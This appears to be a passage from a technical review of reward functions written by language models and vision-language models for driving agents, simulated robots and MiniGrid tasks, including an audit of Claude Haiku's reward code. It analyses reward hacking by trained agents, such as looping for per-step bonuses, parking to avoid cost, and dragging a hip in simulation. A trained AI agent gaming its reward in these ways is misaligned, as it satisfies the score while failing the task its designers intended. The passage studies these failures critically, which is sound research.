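The multiplier term did almost nothing, so any real benefit on Hard must come from the reward bonus, but that bonus was nearly constant. The confidence weight was meant to pick out informative frames, but in videos from Hard its median was between 0.90 and 0.98. With a typical safety score of about 0.62, the agent received roughly 0.06 at every step, regardless of its actions.

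The wording of the sentences also made little difference. Tetteh and Fleming trained agents with two other sets of sentences, one of which contained only "the car is driving safely" and "the car is in an unsafe situation". All three sets gave catastrophe rates between 19% and 23% on Hard, and all three did worse than the baseline on Easy. If CLIP's ability to recognize an imminent crash were responsible, the explicit descriptions should probably have done better than the vague ones. An agent that receives a constant 0.06 per step, without CLIP, would be a useful comparison and easy to run.

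### Safety by standing still

A low cost may only show that the agent has stopped driving, since a parked car rarely hits anything. On Hard, 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for the baseline. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that such passive behaviour may explain part of the improvement.

By a rough calculation, that part could be about half the benefit. Catastrophes can only happen in episodes with cost. The catastrophe rate in those episodes was 27% (19.4 ÷ 71.4) with CLIP and 33% (31.6 ÷ 94.8) without it. Leaving out the passive episodes therefore reduces the benefit from 12 percentage points to 6. This isn't a clean comparison, because the agent may have been passive in the scenarios where driving was most dangerous.

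In FormulaOne, a more extreme case, no agent finished even the first of the track's seven stages in 1,000 test episodes from 20 training runs. Across six methods, average cost and distance travelled had a correlation of 0.98, mostly because the two methods whose agents drove furthest had by far the highest costs.

The June paper had presented FormulaOne as its main success, describing the full CLIP system as the only one that kept a substantial return while holding cost within budget in most runs. But that return included the bonus from CLIP. An agent that receives a bonus of 0.063 at each of 1,000 steps collects 63 without going anywhere, and the agents without the confidence weight had returns of about 64. The full system's return averaged 31.8 in training but only 0.06 in tests without the bonus, where finishing one stage would have earned 10.

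Whether the full system did better or worse than the baseline depended on which baseline was used. Its catastrophe rate was 8.0%, lower than the 18.3% of a baseline with different training settings but higher than the 2.5% of one with matching settings. None of these agents could drive the course, so the comparisons provide little evidence about safety.

### A danger score that sets the speed

Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, had published a different design in March. It builds on VLM-RL, the same group's earlier system, which rewards a frame for resembling one sentence more than another:

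R = 0.5 × sim("The road is clear with no car accidents") − 0.5 × sim("Two cars have collided with each other on the road")

Here sim is CLIP's similarity between the sentence and an overhead view of the road. The second sentence describes a crash that has already happened, so it would not obviously give early warning.

DriveVLM-RL adds a second score for people, cyclists, motorcyclists and animals. A small detection program checks the front camera for them. If it finds any, Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, receives several recent frames, because one picture cannot show whether a pedestrian is walking towards the road or away from it. The model writes a sentence about the risk, such as "a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead", and CLIP compares the frame with that sentence.

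The two scores are added and rescaled to a safety score between 0 and 1, which sets a target speed:

speed reward = 1 − |speed − safety score × top speed| ÷ top speed

If the top speed is 40 km/h and the safety score is 0.25, the target speed is 10 km/h, and a car driving at 40 km/h earns a speed reward of 0.25 instead of 1. The formula multiplies the speed reward by similar factors for staying in lane, pointing the right way and driving smoothly, and a crash brings a large penalty. Each frame's score therefore affects the reward for that frame, whereas the multiplier update used only an average. The formula also discourages standing still, because a stationary car on a clear road earns nothing.

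### Results in a simulated town

Huang and colleagues trained agents in one town of the CARLA simulator with 20 each of cars, pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles. They compared 12 methods with three seeds each and tested them on ten new routes in the same town. The table shows a selection.

| Method | Source of reward | Routes completed | Collisions per episode | Distance per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
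| VLM-RM | CLIP, description of the goal | 0% | 0.00 | 4 m |
| LORD | CLIP, descriptions of danger only | 0% | 0.07 | 4 m |
| VLM-RL | CLIP, one good and one bad sentence | 40% | 0.10 | 138 m |
| DriveVLM-RL | CLIP and Qwen3-VL | 57% | 0.20 | 187 m |
| Chen-SAC | Written by experts | 50% | 0.50 | 162 m |
| Revolve | Code written by a language model | 40% | 0.60 | 134 m |
| Revolve-auto | Code written by a language model | 40% | 0.60 | 129 m |

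Ranking these methods by collisions alone would put VLM-RM first, even though its cars hardly moved. A danger score can cause this. LORD, for example, only penalises scenes that resemble danger, so the agent has little reason to drive.

DriveVLM-RL completed the most routes, but its lead was small. Over ten routes with three seeds each, it succeeded in 17 of 30 runs (57%), compared with 15 for the expert-written reward. It also had twice as many collisions per episode as VLM-RL.

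The paper puts more weight on the average speed at impact, which was 1.75 km/h for DriveVLM-RL and 10.09 km/h for VLM-RL. The two drove at about the same average speed, so DriveVLM-RL's agents may well have been braking before contact. But the 1.75 figure has a standard deviation of 3.02 over three runs. Since speeds can't be negative, one run must have averaged about 5 km/h and the other two close to zero. The result is based on so few collisions that it could easily change with more runs.

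### Collision rates for model-written reward code

Revolve and Revolve-auto use an evolutionary search over reward programs, much as Eureka does. At the end of training, Revolve's agents collided in 76.7% of episodes and Revolve-auto's in 93.0%, compared with 19.0% for DriveVLM-RL. Huang and colleagues conclude that reward code written by a language model cannot reliably encode safe driving in mixed traffic.

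The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because these baselines come from a paper that proposes a rival method. That paper took the best reward function that Revolve's search had already produced and trained new agents on it in its own town. It did not run a new search there, so the language model had no chance to revise the code after the agents started hitting cyclists. The experiment shows that two finished reward functions transferred badly to new traffic, but not what a search in that traffic would have found.

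The ranking also depends on the measure. Per kilometre, Revolve had 1.18 collisions and Revolve-auto 0.81, both fewer than DriveVLM-RL's 1.61. These figures are hard to reconcile with the first set. An episode ends at the first collision, and DriveVLM-RL's agents drove 1.35 km per episode on average, so a collision in 19% of episodes should mean about 0.14 collisions per kilometre. One possible reason is that the per-kilometre figure averages the rates of individual episodes, so a crash after a few metres would raise it greatly.

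### Driving without a collision penalty

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues removed the crash penalty to see whether an agent could learn to avoid people from the scores alone. Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist carried no penalty and did not end the episode. Hitting a vehicle still ended the episode, so the agent lost any later reward.

DriveVLM-RL's agents hit pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists 476 times on average during training, compared with 608 times for VLM-RL and 556 for ChatScene-PPO, an expert-written reward for smooth driving. The standard deviation for DriveVLM-RL was 176, so the ranking is uncertain. By the end of training, its agents were still hitting someone in 27% of episodes, compared with 34% for VLM-RL. The abstract calls the collision rates in this experiment low, which is hard to reconcile with the 27% figure. VLM-RL was better at avoiding vehicles,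 perhaps because its sentences are about car accidents.

The agents also drove badly in four towns they had not trained in. On average, DriveVLM-RL completed 5.8% of routes there, VLM-RL 6.8% and ChatScene-PPO 14.3%. DriveVLM-RL had the lowest impact speed in all four towns, averaging 4.9 km/h against about 11 km/h for the other two agents.

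## Tests on physical robots

Researchers usually train a robot's policy in a simulator and then move it to the physical robot, where a fall can do damage. Policies often perform worse after the move. A simulator uses estimates of friction, weight and motor strength, and may leave out some effects, such as how a soft ball deforms under a foot. It also gives the policy exact positions, which a physical robot has to estimate from cameras and joint sensors.

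A reward search like Eureka's can widen the gap between simulated and real performance, because it keeps whichever reward scores highest in the simulator. A simulated robot can often raise its score by overworking its motors or moving in ways that a real robot could not.

### How DrEureka prepares a policy for hardware

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, adapted Eureka to this problem. They combined it with *domain randomisation*, which means varying the simulator's physical parameters during training so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions. If the range is too narrow, it may not include the real world. If it is too wide, the task may become too hard to learn. DrEureka uses GPT-4 to write the reward and to choose the ranges:

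1. GPT-4 writes and revises reward functions in a Eureka search, with a safety instruction added to the prompt. For walking, the instruction asks for smooth, steady movement, gives a target height for the robot's body and warns against reaching the limits of the joints.
2. A program tests the resulting policy in altered simulations, changing one parameter at a time. The lowest and highest values at which the policy still works become the limits for that parameter.
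3. GPT-4 receives these limits and decides which parameters to vary and by how much. It produces 16 independent sets of ranges.
4. PPO trains new policies on the same reward with each set of ranges.

The program tried changing gravity by up to 10 m/s² and found that the walking policy could cope with changes of up to 1 m/s². In one of its answers, GPT-4 narrowed this range to 0.2 m/s², explaining that small changes would simulate gentle slopes.

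### Walking and turning a cube

The walking test used a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot with 12 joints, on a five-metre track in a laboratory. The target speed was 2 m/s. The baseline was a reward and a set of ranges that other researchers had designed for the same robot.

| Reward | Ranges | Speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 1.32 m/s | 4.17 m |
| GPT-4 | No variation | 1.21 m/s | 4.17 m |
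| GPT-4 | Human | 1.35 m/s | 4.83 m |
| GPT-4 | Random choice within the limits | 0.98 m/s | 2.81 m |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, without the limits | 0.09 m/s | 0.31 m |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, average of 16 sets | 1.66 m/s | 4.64 m |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, best of 16 sets | 1.83 m/s | 5.00 m |

DrEureka's best policy was 39% faster than the baseline on this track, but it was chosen from 16 policies using the same test that measured its speed. The average across all 16 was 26% faster, which is a fairer comparison. The baseline also had a harder training task, because it learned to walk at many speeds and DrEureka's policies learned only one.

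Policies trained with GPT-4's reward and the human ranges were about as fast as those from the fully human design, so most of the gain seems to come from the ranges. But GPT-4 could not choose good ranges from general knowledge alone. Without the limits from step 2, 15 of the 16 policies moved so jerkily that the researchers considered them dangerous and scored them as zero. Many immediately triggered the robot's automatic power cut-off.

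The differences between the middle rows of the table are uncertain. Ma and colleagues trained with three seeds for each set of ranges, and several of the averages could come from just three runs. For instance, runs of 5, 5 and 4.5 metres would give the 4.83-metre average and its published standard deviation of 0.29.

The best policy also matched or beat the baseline on artificial grass, on a pavement and with socks on the robot's feet.

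In a second test, a LEAP hand, a low-cost robot hand with 16 joints, had 20 seconds to turn a cube that it could not see. The human-designed policy turned it 3.24 radians, about half a turn, and DrEureka's best policy turned it 9.39 radians, about one and a half turns. That is 2.9 times as much rotation, or 190% more, though Ma and colleagues describe it as nearly 300% more. On average, DrEureka's policies turned the cube 4.67 radians and held it for 16.3 seconds, while the human-designed policy held it for the full 20.

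DrEureka has no way to predict which of its 16 policies will work best on the robot. Each policy trains in its own version of the simulator, so their simulated scores aren't comparable. The researchers had to run all of them on the robot, including any that might have damaged it.

### Balancing on a ball

In the best-known DrEureka experiment, the Go1 balanced and walked on an inflated yoga ball 34 inches across. The simulator could model the ball only as a rigid object. The prompt for choosing the ranges included this limitation, and GPT-4 chose wide ranges for the ball's bounciness and friction.

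In the laboratory, the robot stayed on the ball for 15.4 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 4.2. It lasted 10.7 seconds in simulation, where the training conditions included random pushes and large changes in physics. Outdoors, it stayed on for more than four minutes on grass, pavements and wooden bridges, even when someone kicked the ball or let the air out of it.

In the laboratory, a person held the robot on a leash to keep it within about a metre and to catch it if it fell. The researchers kept the leash horizontal so that it would not lift the robot, but a horizontal leash can still help the robot balance by stopping it from drifting sideways. The outdoor runs used controls that limited the robot's speed. The four-minute figure is a demonstration rather than an average. There was also no human baseline, because nobody had designed a reward for this task before.

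### Leaving out the safety instruction

To test the safety instruction, Ma and colleagues removed it from the walking prompt and ran the reward search again. They trained a policy on each reward without varying the physics, so that only the reward differed.

| Prompt | Speed in simulation | Speed on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| With safety instruction | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |
| Without safety instruction | 1.83 m/s | 0 m/s |

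Without the instruction, the simulated robot learned to run while dragging three feet and its hip along the ground. The real robot fell face-first at the starting line, although this reward had scored higher in simulation than the one generated with the instruction.

The two reward functions show how this happened. The one from the shorter prompt adds a reward for speed to small penalties for sudden changes in action and for rotation. It has no term for posture, so dragging a hip costs nothing. The other multiplies five factors:

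reward = speed × height × uprightness × joint limits × smoothness

Each factor is at most 1, so the robot can't make up for bad posture by going faster. The height factor is e^(−5 × error), with the error in metres, so a body 10 cm too low reduces the reward by 39%. If any joint goes past its limit, the joint factor is zero and so is the reward for that step.

The instruction to GPT-4 combined a general warning to be careful with a description of the correct posture, down to a body height of 0.34 metres, so it is hard to tell which part mattered. Testing a prompt with only the warning would separate their effects. The prompts for the other tasks contained similar expert details. The cube prompt set a modest target speed because the simulator measured fast spins wrongly, and the ball prompt included a suggested scale for the penalty on motor force. DrEureka reduces the work of tuning a reward,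 but someone still has to know how the simulator and the robot can go wrong. The instruction also covered only the robot's own movement, so protecting people nearby would require a different reward or a shield.

### A reward for a planner

A reward written by a language model can also control a robot without any learning. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) passed the reward to a planner called MuJoCo MPC. At each moment, the planner searches in simulation for a short sequence of actions that earns a high reward. The robot starts to carry it out, and the planner searches again from the new state. Because there is no policy to train, a user can watch the result at once and ask for changes.

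GPT-4 first expands the user's instruction into a description of the movement, following a template. It then writes code that sets the numbers in a reward of the form

R = −Σ wᵢ × nᵢ(rᵢ)

Here each rᵢ is a gap between what the robot is doing and what it should do, such as its actual height minus the target height. The function nᵢ turns the gap into a penalty, and the weight wᵢ sets how much that penalty counts. People wrote the list of possible gaps in advance, and GPT-4 chooses the targets and weights. This makes the reward more predictable than Eureka's free-form code but limits what it can express.

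The system handled about 90% of 17 simulated tasks with a four-legged robot and a robot hand, compared with 50% for a baseline in which the language model combined ready-made movements. The researchers generated ten answers for each task and tested each one 50 times. Without the first step, GPT-4 often left out something obvious. For example, when asked to open a drawer, it included a reward for the drawer being open but none for moving the hand to the handle.

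Yu and colleagues' physical test was much smaller. Their pictures and videos show a real arm pushing and grasping objects but don't establish a success rate. The planner needed the objects' positions, which came from an image detector and a depth camera, with a printed marker to locate the table. The planner also tended to find fast, acrobatic movements that real hardware could not perform. The researchers corrected this by hand, adding a term to reward steady motion, whereas DrEureka addressed the same problem with its safety instruction.

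### Choosing among skills the robot already has

SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, introduced, uses the language model at a higher level. The robot already has a set of skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". For each skill, the system multiplies two numbers:

score = p(skill is a useful next step | instruction) × p(skill will succeed | current state)

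The first number comes from PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. The second is the *affordance*, an estimate of whether the robot can carry out the skill now. For picking things up, the researchers trained this estimate with reinforcement learning in a simulator. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected return without discounting is the probability of success. For placing objects and moving around, they used simpler rules based on the gripper and on distance. The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, adds it to the plan and repeats the calculation until "done" scores highest.

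The project website for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* describes a case in which PaLM favored "pick up the sponge" although the robot couldn't yet do so. Suppose, using invented numbers, that PaLM gives that skill 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3, while their affordances are 0.05 and 0.9. Multiplying each pair gives scores of 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for the sponge first, as it did in the real example.

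The tests used a one-armed mobile robot, 15 objects and 101 instructions. They took place first in a mock kitchen, where the robot's skills had been trained, and then in a real office kitchen. Three people judged each plan and each attempt, and at least two had to agree for either to count as a success. The results are consistent with one attempt per instruction in each kitchen.

| Instructions | Mock kitchen: correct plan / task done | Real kitchen: correct plan / task done | Correct plan without affordances |
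|---|---|---|---|
| All 101 | 84% / 74% | 81% / 60% | 67% |
| 15 that need one skill | 100% / 100% | 93% / 87% | 73% |
| 11 that depend on the robot's situation | 64% / 55% | 64% / 55% | 18% |
| 15 that need many steps | 73% / 47% | 73% / 47% | 67% |

The affordances helped most where the right action depended on what the robot had already done, raising the number of correct plans from 2 to 7 out of 11.

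Moving to the real kitchen hardly affected planning but reduced the share of tasks completed by 14 points, so most of the extra failures came from the robot's skills. The system planned all 21 drawer tasks correctly but completed only a third of them, so a better language model would not have helped there. It can help on other tasks. In the mock kitchen, using FLAN, a smaller model, lowered the planning success rate from 84% to 70% and the task completion rate from 74% to 61%.

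Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the affordances. On long tasks, PaLM often stopped too early, for example after the robot had brought one of two objects. It also did poorly on requests such as "a snack that isn't an apple". The system had no general way to detect that a skill had failed, since the affordances were its only feedback from the kitchen.

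Affordances also don't account for side effects. If the robot can nearly always pick up a glass but sometimes knocks over the one beside it, "pick up the glass" still gets a high score. The researchers addressed such accidents only by removing from the training data attempts in which the robot hit its surroundings or disturbed other objects.

The skills also depended on 68,000 demonstrations, which human operators recorded on ten robots over 11 months. The robots made another 276,000 attempts on their own, which added only 12,000 successful examples. Everyday Robots, the company that built the robots, called SayCan an experiment and said robots that can turn any instruction into concrete tasks were a long way off.

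### Physical tests and field use since 2025

Some recent work uses real robots to check a reward without letting a policy control the machine. In *Causal Reward World Models* (2026), people remotely operated a CASBOT W1, a mobile robot that can handle objects, and recorded successful and failed attempts at three tasks, including picking up a cube and lifting a pot. The researchers then calculated the reward each generated function would have given for each attempt. In about 96.5% of comparisons between a success and a failure, the success had the higher average reward per step.

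This avoids the risk of a fall, but it tests only whether the reward identifies success. An agent trained on the reward may find ways to fail that no human operator would try. Like CARD's check on stored attempts, the comparison can miss reward flooding.

*Large Reward Models* (2026) uses rewards from a vision-language model to improve a policy that runs on a real robot. In its side-by-side examples, the adapted policy avoids several kinds of mistake that the original made, but these examples can't establish how often the adapted policy fails.

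In industrial control, *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (Cai, Fu and colleagues, 2025) suggests using language models to interpret the state of a network, design rewards and guide decisions such as transmission power and drone routes. Its case studies describe future scenarios for drone, vehicle and satellite networks, not networks already in service.

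## Controlled audits of model-written rewards

Most of the experiments so far compare whole systems, so it is hard to tell whether a gain came from the language model, the search around it or extra training. An audit keeps the task and the learning algorithm fixed and changes one part at a time. The most detailed audit of model-written rewards is the study by Wang and colleagues that supplied the DoorKey figures in the opening section. They published it in May 2026 and revised it in October, with corrected results for the one task that contains lava.

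The main experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to write the rewards and PPO to train the agents. There were 13 tasks: nine from MiniGrid, two in which a simulated arm reaches for a target, and two in which a simulated body runs or hops. Most conditions had ten seeds, and Haiku wrote a separate reward function for each. The table gives success rates over the last 100 training episodes on the eight MiniGrid tasks without lava. RND is the bonus for visiting unfamiliar states.

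| Task | No shaping | One-shot | After diagnosed revision | Hand-written | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 13.2% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% | 10.4% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% | 0.0% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% | 6.1% |
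| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| MultiRoom, six rooms | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The one-shot average on DoorKey-8×8 has a standard deviation of 47.3 points, which means that most agents solved the task either nearly every time or hardly ever. On DoorKey-5×5, where plain PPO works well on its own, a first-draft reward from Haiku made the average worse.

These results understate RND's performance because its weight was not tuned. At a tenth of that weight, RND solved DoorKey-5×5 every time, but none of the three weights tested achieved more than 1% success on DoorKey-8×8. Adding RND to Haiku's one-shot rewards reduced success on DoorKey-8×8 from 58.3% to 0.1%.

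### Flooding and misread interfaces

The prompt required Haiku to give each bonus only once and keep it small compared with the goal reward, but reward flooding still occurred. One function for DoorKey-8×8 gave 0.02 for every forward step, and the agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a high reward while reaching the goal in only about 5% of episodes. The earlier calculation for a bonus of that size predicts this behavior.

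Another first draft gave the agent 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step it held the key while the door was closed. For an agent that has not yet found the goal, opening the door is worth a one-time 0.25. With a discount factor of 0.99, leaving it closed is worth up to 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 1.0, so the agent can get more reward by holding the key and never opening the door.

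The other common fault is misreading the interface. MiniGrid numbers its actions, with 0 for turning left and 2 for moving forward. Some functions treated the numbers as compass directions, although the prompt listed their meanings. Others relied on information that MiniGrid doesn't supply. These mistakes can be hard to notice because they don't necessarily crash the program. The published code returns empty text when a message is missing, so the agent would never receive a bonus that depended on that message.

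Wang and colleagues labelled 49 reward functions that had gone through revision. They found flooding in 23 and a misread interface in 17, while the other nine had rarer faults, a mixture of faults or no clear fault. Misreading was more common in MiniGrid, and flooding was more common in the physics simulations. The sample leaves out functions that worked the first time, so it can't show how often model-written rewards fail.

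As a check, a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled the same functions, and its labels matched the original ones for 35 of them. It found all 17 misread interfaces but only 15 of the 23 cases of flooding, so an automatic reviewer like this would miss many cases of flooding.

### One program before and after revision

The agent succeeded in 29% of trial episodes under the draft with the 0.01 bonus. In the next version, Haiku removed the bonus and added a reward for getting further to the right, where the door and goal are. The success rate rose to 67%, then to 78% after another revision, and reached 99% in the final training run.

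Wang and colleagues partly attribute the improvement to tracking rightward progress, but the final program they print only records that progress and doesn't reward it. The program gives 0.2 for the key and 0.3 for the door, and subtracts 0.05 per step once the agent has stayed on one square for more than 60 steps. Apart from that penalty, it is close to the first draft with the faulty bonus removed, so removing that bonus may have mattered more here than adding a clever reward.

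### Whether the diagnosis helps

The revision prompt contains the old code, the success rate and mean reward from a trial run, a list of common faults, and labels such as a warning of reward hacking. Simple rules produce the labels. For example, the warning appears when the mean reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. To find out which parts of the prompt matter, the researchers removed some of them and repeated the revisions with ten seeds, though one condition had only nine successful runs.

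| How the reward was chosen | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 58.3% | 31.2% | 15.8% |
| Best of three independent drafts | 92.3% | 60.1% | 24.3% |
| Revision with numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Revision with numbers and the fixed list of faults | 87.6% | 70.7% | Not tested |
| Revision with numbers, list and labels | 97.6% | 86.7% | 24.3% |

Telling Haiku only that the results were poor did not reliably help. The full prompt beat a prompt with numbers alone by 29.0 points on DoorKey-8×8 (95% interval: 7.9 to 53.5) and by 75.2 points on KeyCorridor.

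The fixed list accounts for much of this. On KeyCorridor, it raised success by 59.2 points over numbers alone (interval 32.1 to 83.5). On DoorKey-8×8, the gain was 19.0 points, but this result is statistically inconclusive.

It is also unclear whether the labels help. They added 10.0 points on DoorKey-8×8 (interval −1.8 to 30.3) and 16.0 on KeyCorridor (interval −13.6 to 46.7), but both intervals include zero. Nearly all of the DoorKey gain comes from one of the ten seeds, which reached 1% with the fixed list and 100% with the labels. That 99-point difference adds 9.9 points to the ten-seed average.

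The list is also a form of human help. Its instruction not to give per-step bonuses and its explanation that action 2 means forward directly correct the two main faults. The original one-shot prompt had no such list, so comparing a first draft with the full method mixes the effect of revision with that of better instructions.

Choosing the best of three drafts did nearly as well as revision with the same number of episodes. The gaps of 5.3 points on DoorKey-8×8 and 26.6 on KeyCorridor are both unresolved. A rough calculation shows why selection works so well on DoorKey. If 58% of drafts succeed completely and the rest fail completely, the chance that at least one of three is good is

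1 − 0.42³ = 92.6%

which is very close to the observed 92.3%. This assumes that a short trial run can identify the good draft.

Extra training can't explain the DoorKey result. After 4,500 episodes instead of 3,000, agents reached 4.7% success without reward shaping and 57.9% with a first-draft reward. On KeyCorridor, however, the extra episodes raised success with a first-draft reward from 31.2% to 54.8%, closing more than two fifths of the gap to the revised rewards.

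### Unstable results on KeyCorridor

The researchers also removed one diagnostic rule at a time, using three seeds per test. Without the reward-hacking rule, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, while on DoorKey-8×8 it barely changed, from 93% to 95%. They suggest that the rule raises false alarms, which is plausible because one-time bonuses of 0.3 for a key and 0.3 for a door together exceed the limit of 0.5. The rule can therefore flag an agent that is making real progress but rarely finishes.

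Other tests make this explanation doubtful. Raising the limit to 1.0 should also have reduced false alarms, yet success on KeyCorridor was 48.2%, compared with 53.2% at the usual limit. A rule for detecting stalled learning was never active, because it needs more than 1,000 trial episodes to operate and the trials lasted 500. Success still fell from 71% to 18% when the rule was removed, so the drop must have come from chance differences in the programs or the training.

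The same caution applies to the headline figure of 86.7%. The same complete system reached 71%, 55.2%, 53.2% and 40% in smaller repeats for the other tests. Weighting all five results by their number of seeds gives about 67%, slightly below the 70.7% for the fixed list without labels. The complete system's results were much steadier on DoorKey-8×8, where the repeats stayed above 90%.

### Luck in the program and luck in training

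In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues trained agents on each of five reward functions with each of five seeds. If the choice of program matters most, results should differ between functions but stay similar across the five seeds for each one. The estimate of the variance due to the program is

σ²_program = (MS_program − MS_residual) ÷ 5

MS_program measures how much the five functions' averages differ, scaled up to the level of single runs, and MS_residual measures the variation that neither the function nor the seed explains.

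The program accounted for an estimated 96% of the variance on DoorKey-8×8 (interval 66% to 100%) and about 50% on KeyCorridor (interval 0% to 90%). The estimates were only 19% for Reacher, one of the arm tasks, and 7% for the hopping robot, also with wide intervals.

These differences affect how many training runs a reward search should use to judge each program. Ma and colleagues judged each of Eureka's intermediate rewards on a single PPO run. On a task like DoorKey-8×8, one run is probably enough to tell a good program from a bad one. But if the seed matters as much as it appears to for the hopping robot, a search that relies on single runs can easily pick a program that did well only because of its seed.

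### Tasks where revision did not help

In FourRooms, plain PPO had the highest success rate, at 27.2%, and even the hand-written reward lowered success. The paper suggests that intermediate bonuses interfere with exploration in an open layout. With or without an added reward, success stayed at or below 1% on BlockedUnlockPickup, where an object blocks the door, and on the six-room version of MultiRoom.

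Both locomotion tasks already give a reward at every step, so agents don't need subgoals to begin learning. The simulated runner's average return was 1,864 without shaping, 2,190 with the first draft of the shaping reward and 2,215 after revision, which is not a statistically significant improvement. The hopping robot's average returns were 453, 485 and 472. Training it without shaping for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000 raised its return to 882, so it mainly needed more training.

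The design of the original diagnosis made results worse. Locomotion has no success criterion, so the software recorded a success rate of zero even though the running robot's mean reward was around 2,000. This mismatch triggered the reward-hacking warning after every trial, and the model responded by deleting useful parts of the reward. A replacement rule based on the trend in returns stopped the false warnings but did not produce a reliable gain.

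Results were more encouraging on the arm tasks, where first drafts raised success on Reacher from 65.0% to 77.0% and revision raised it on FetchReach from 6.5% to 12.8%. Nine of the study's 12 main comparisons, including these two, remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The researchers focused the 12 comparisons on tasks where they expected revision to help most, and left out FourRooms and Lava Gap.

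### The corrected lava result

Lava Gap is the only MiniGrid task in the audit where a wrong step ends the episode, and the October correction reversed its result.

| Version | No shaping | One-shot | After revision | Hand-written | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 64.4% | 64.3% | 88.8% | 63.6% | 85.5% |
| October 2026 | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% | 52.3% |

In May, revision appeared to give the best results, with RND close behind. In the corrected figures, both did worse than plain PPO, and Haiku's first drafts did worst of all. The ten-point gap between plain PPO and revised rewards could be due to chance, since the plain PPO average is uncertain by about 15 points either way. Even so, the correction removes the earlier evidence that revision helps agents cross lava.

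Wang and colleagues attribute the change to corrected accounting of task success but don't explain the error. The original software may have counted some deaths as successes if the agent had earned a bonus before dying. This would explain why the figure without shaping stayed the same while those for Haiku's rewards and RND fell sharply. It would also explain why only Lava Gap changed, because the other MiniGrid tasks have no failure that ends an episode early.

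The paper doesn't count lava deaths separately, so the results can't show whether Haiku's rewards made the agents more reckless or more hesitant. A bonus for approaching the gap could plausibly make them reckless, because an agent that falls into the lava on the next step keeps the bonus.

### Stronger models and equal budgets

A small test in the May version used Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 on four tasks with three seeds each. The quality of first drafts varied widely for more than one model, but the samples were too small to rank the models. The October version added comparisons with matched prompts for Haiku 4.5 and two more capable models, Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Effects varied by task and model, and none of the six comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It is therefore unclear whether stronger models still need diagnosed revision.

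The October version also tested a small population search, in which the language model writes several candidate programs and the search keeps the better ones. With four queries and the same number of training episodes, it was competitive with diagnosed revision. Like the result for the best of three drafts, this suggests that much of the benefit comes from trying several programs.

Whether selection would keep up with a larger budget is less certain. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) studied how to divide a fixed number of search steps when a language model writes the control program itself. If F₁(x) is the chance that the first run ends with a score no higher than x, and so on for the other runs, then for independent runs

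P(best score ≤ x) = F₁(x) × F₂(x) × …

If each run has a 40% chance of missing a target, two runs have a 16% chance of both missing it. Several runs of 10 to 20 steps did about as well as the best division of the budget found in hindsight. Independent single attempts fell clearly behind as the budget grew, and runs of 30 steps also did worse. If reward programs behave similarly, revision should outperform simple selection once the budget allows more than a few attempts.

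*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) compared a system that learned to propose better rewards for training a language model with a random search that used the same amount of computing. The random search found a reward slightly better than one based only on correct answers, but it finished 2.7% below the learning system. The language model solved school mathematics problems, so the size of the difference may not carry over to control agents.

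*Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) compares methods of searching for control agents' rewards, giving each the same number of evaluations. In the paper's own method, a language-model agent looks up earlier scores, training curves, error messages and its own notes before it writes the next batch of rewards. Li, Tan and Wang report a 29.9% higher success rate in manipulation and a 192.8% higher score in power-grid control than the average of the baselines. That average is easier to beat than the best baseline.

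Liu and colleagues' comparison of MLREF and Eureka is also uneven despite near-equal budgets, because MLREF kept the best of three searches while Eureka had only one. The extra starts could account for some of MLREF's lead.

No published test yet appears to give a human expert as many training runs as the language model. Such a test would be especially useful on KeyCorridor, where the hand-written reward reached only 29.2% and an expert might well have improved it after a few trials.

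### Whether the models remember the benchmarks

MiniGrid is public, and Wang and colleagues cannot tell whether it was in the language models' training data. If it was, the models might have recalled a known solution instead of working one out from the description. The models misread the action numbers, which suggests that any recall was imperfect but doesn't rule it out.

Renaming the objects in an environment is not enough to test whether a model relies on memory, because unfamiliar names can make a task harder even for a model that has nothing to remember. In *ALIAS* (2026), researchers replaced every name chosen by the original writers in 111 formal software specifications, which describe exactly how a system may behave, and checked that the behaviour stayed the same. Even on tasks that the models had never seen, renaming reduced correctness by 4.9 points for Qwen and 1.3 points for Gemma.

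A better test of rewards would rename both a published environment and a newly written one. With S for the trained agent's success rate, the estimated effect of recall would be

(S_published − S_published, renamed) − (S_new − S_new, renamed)

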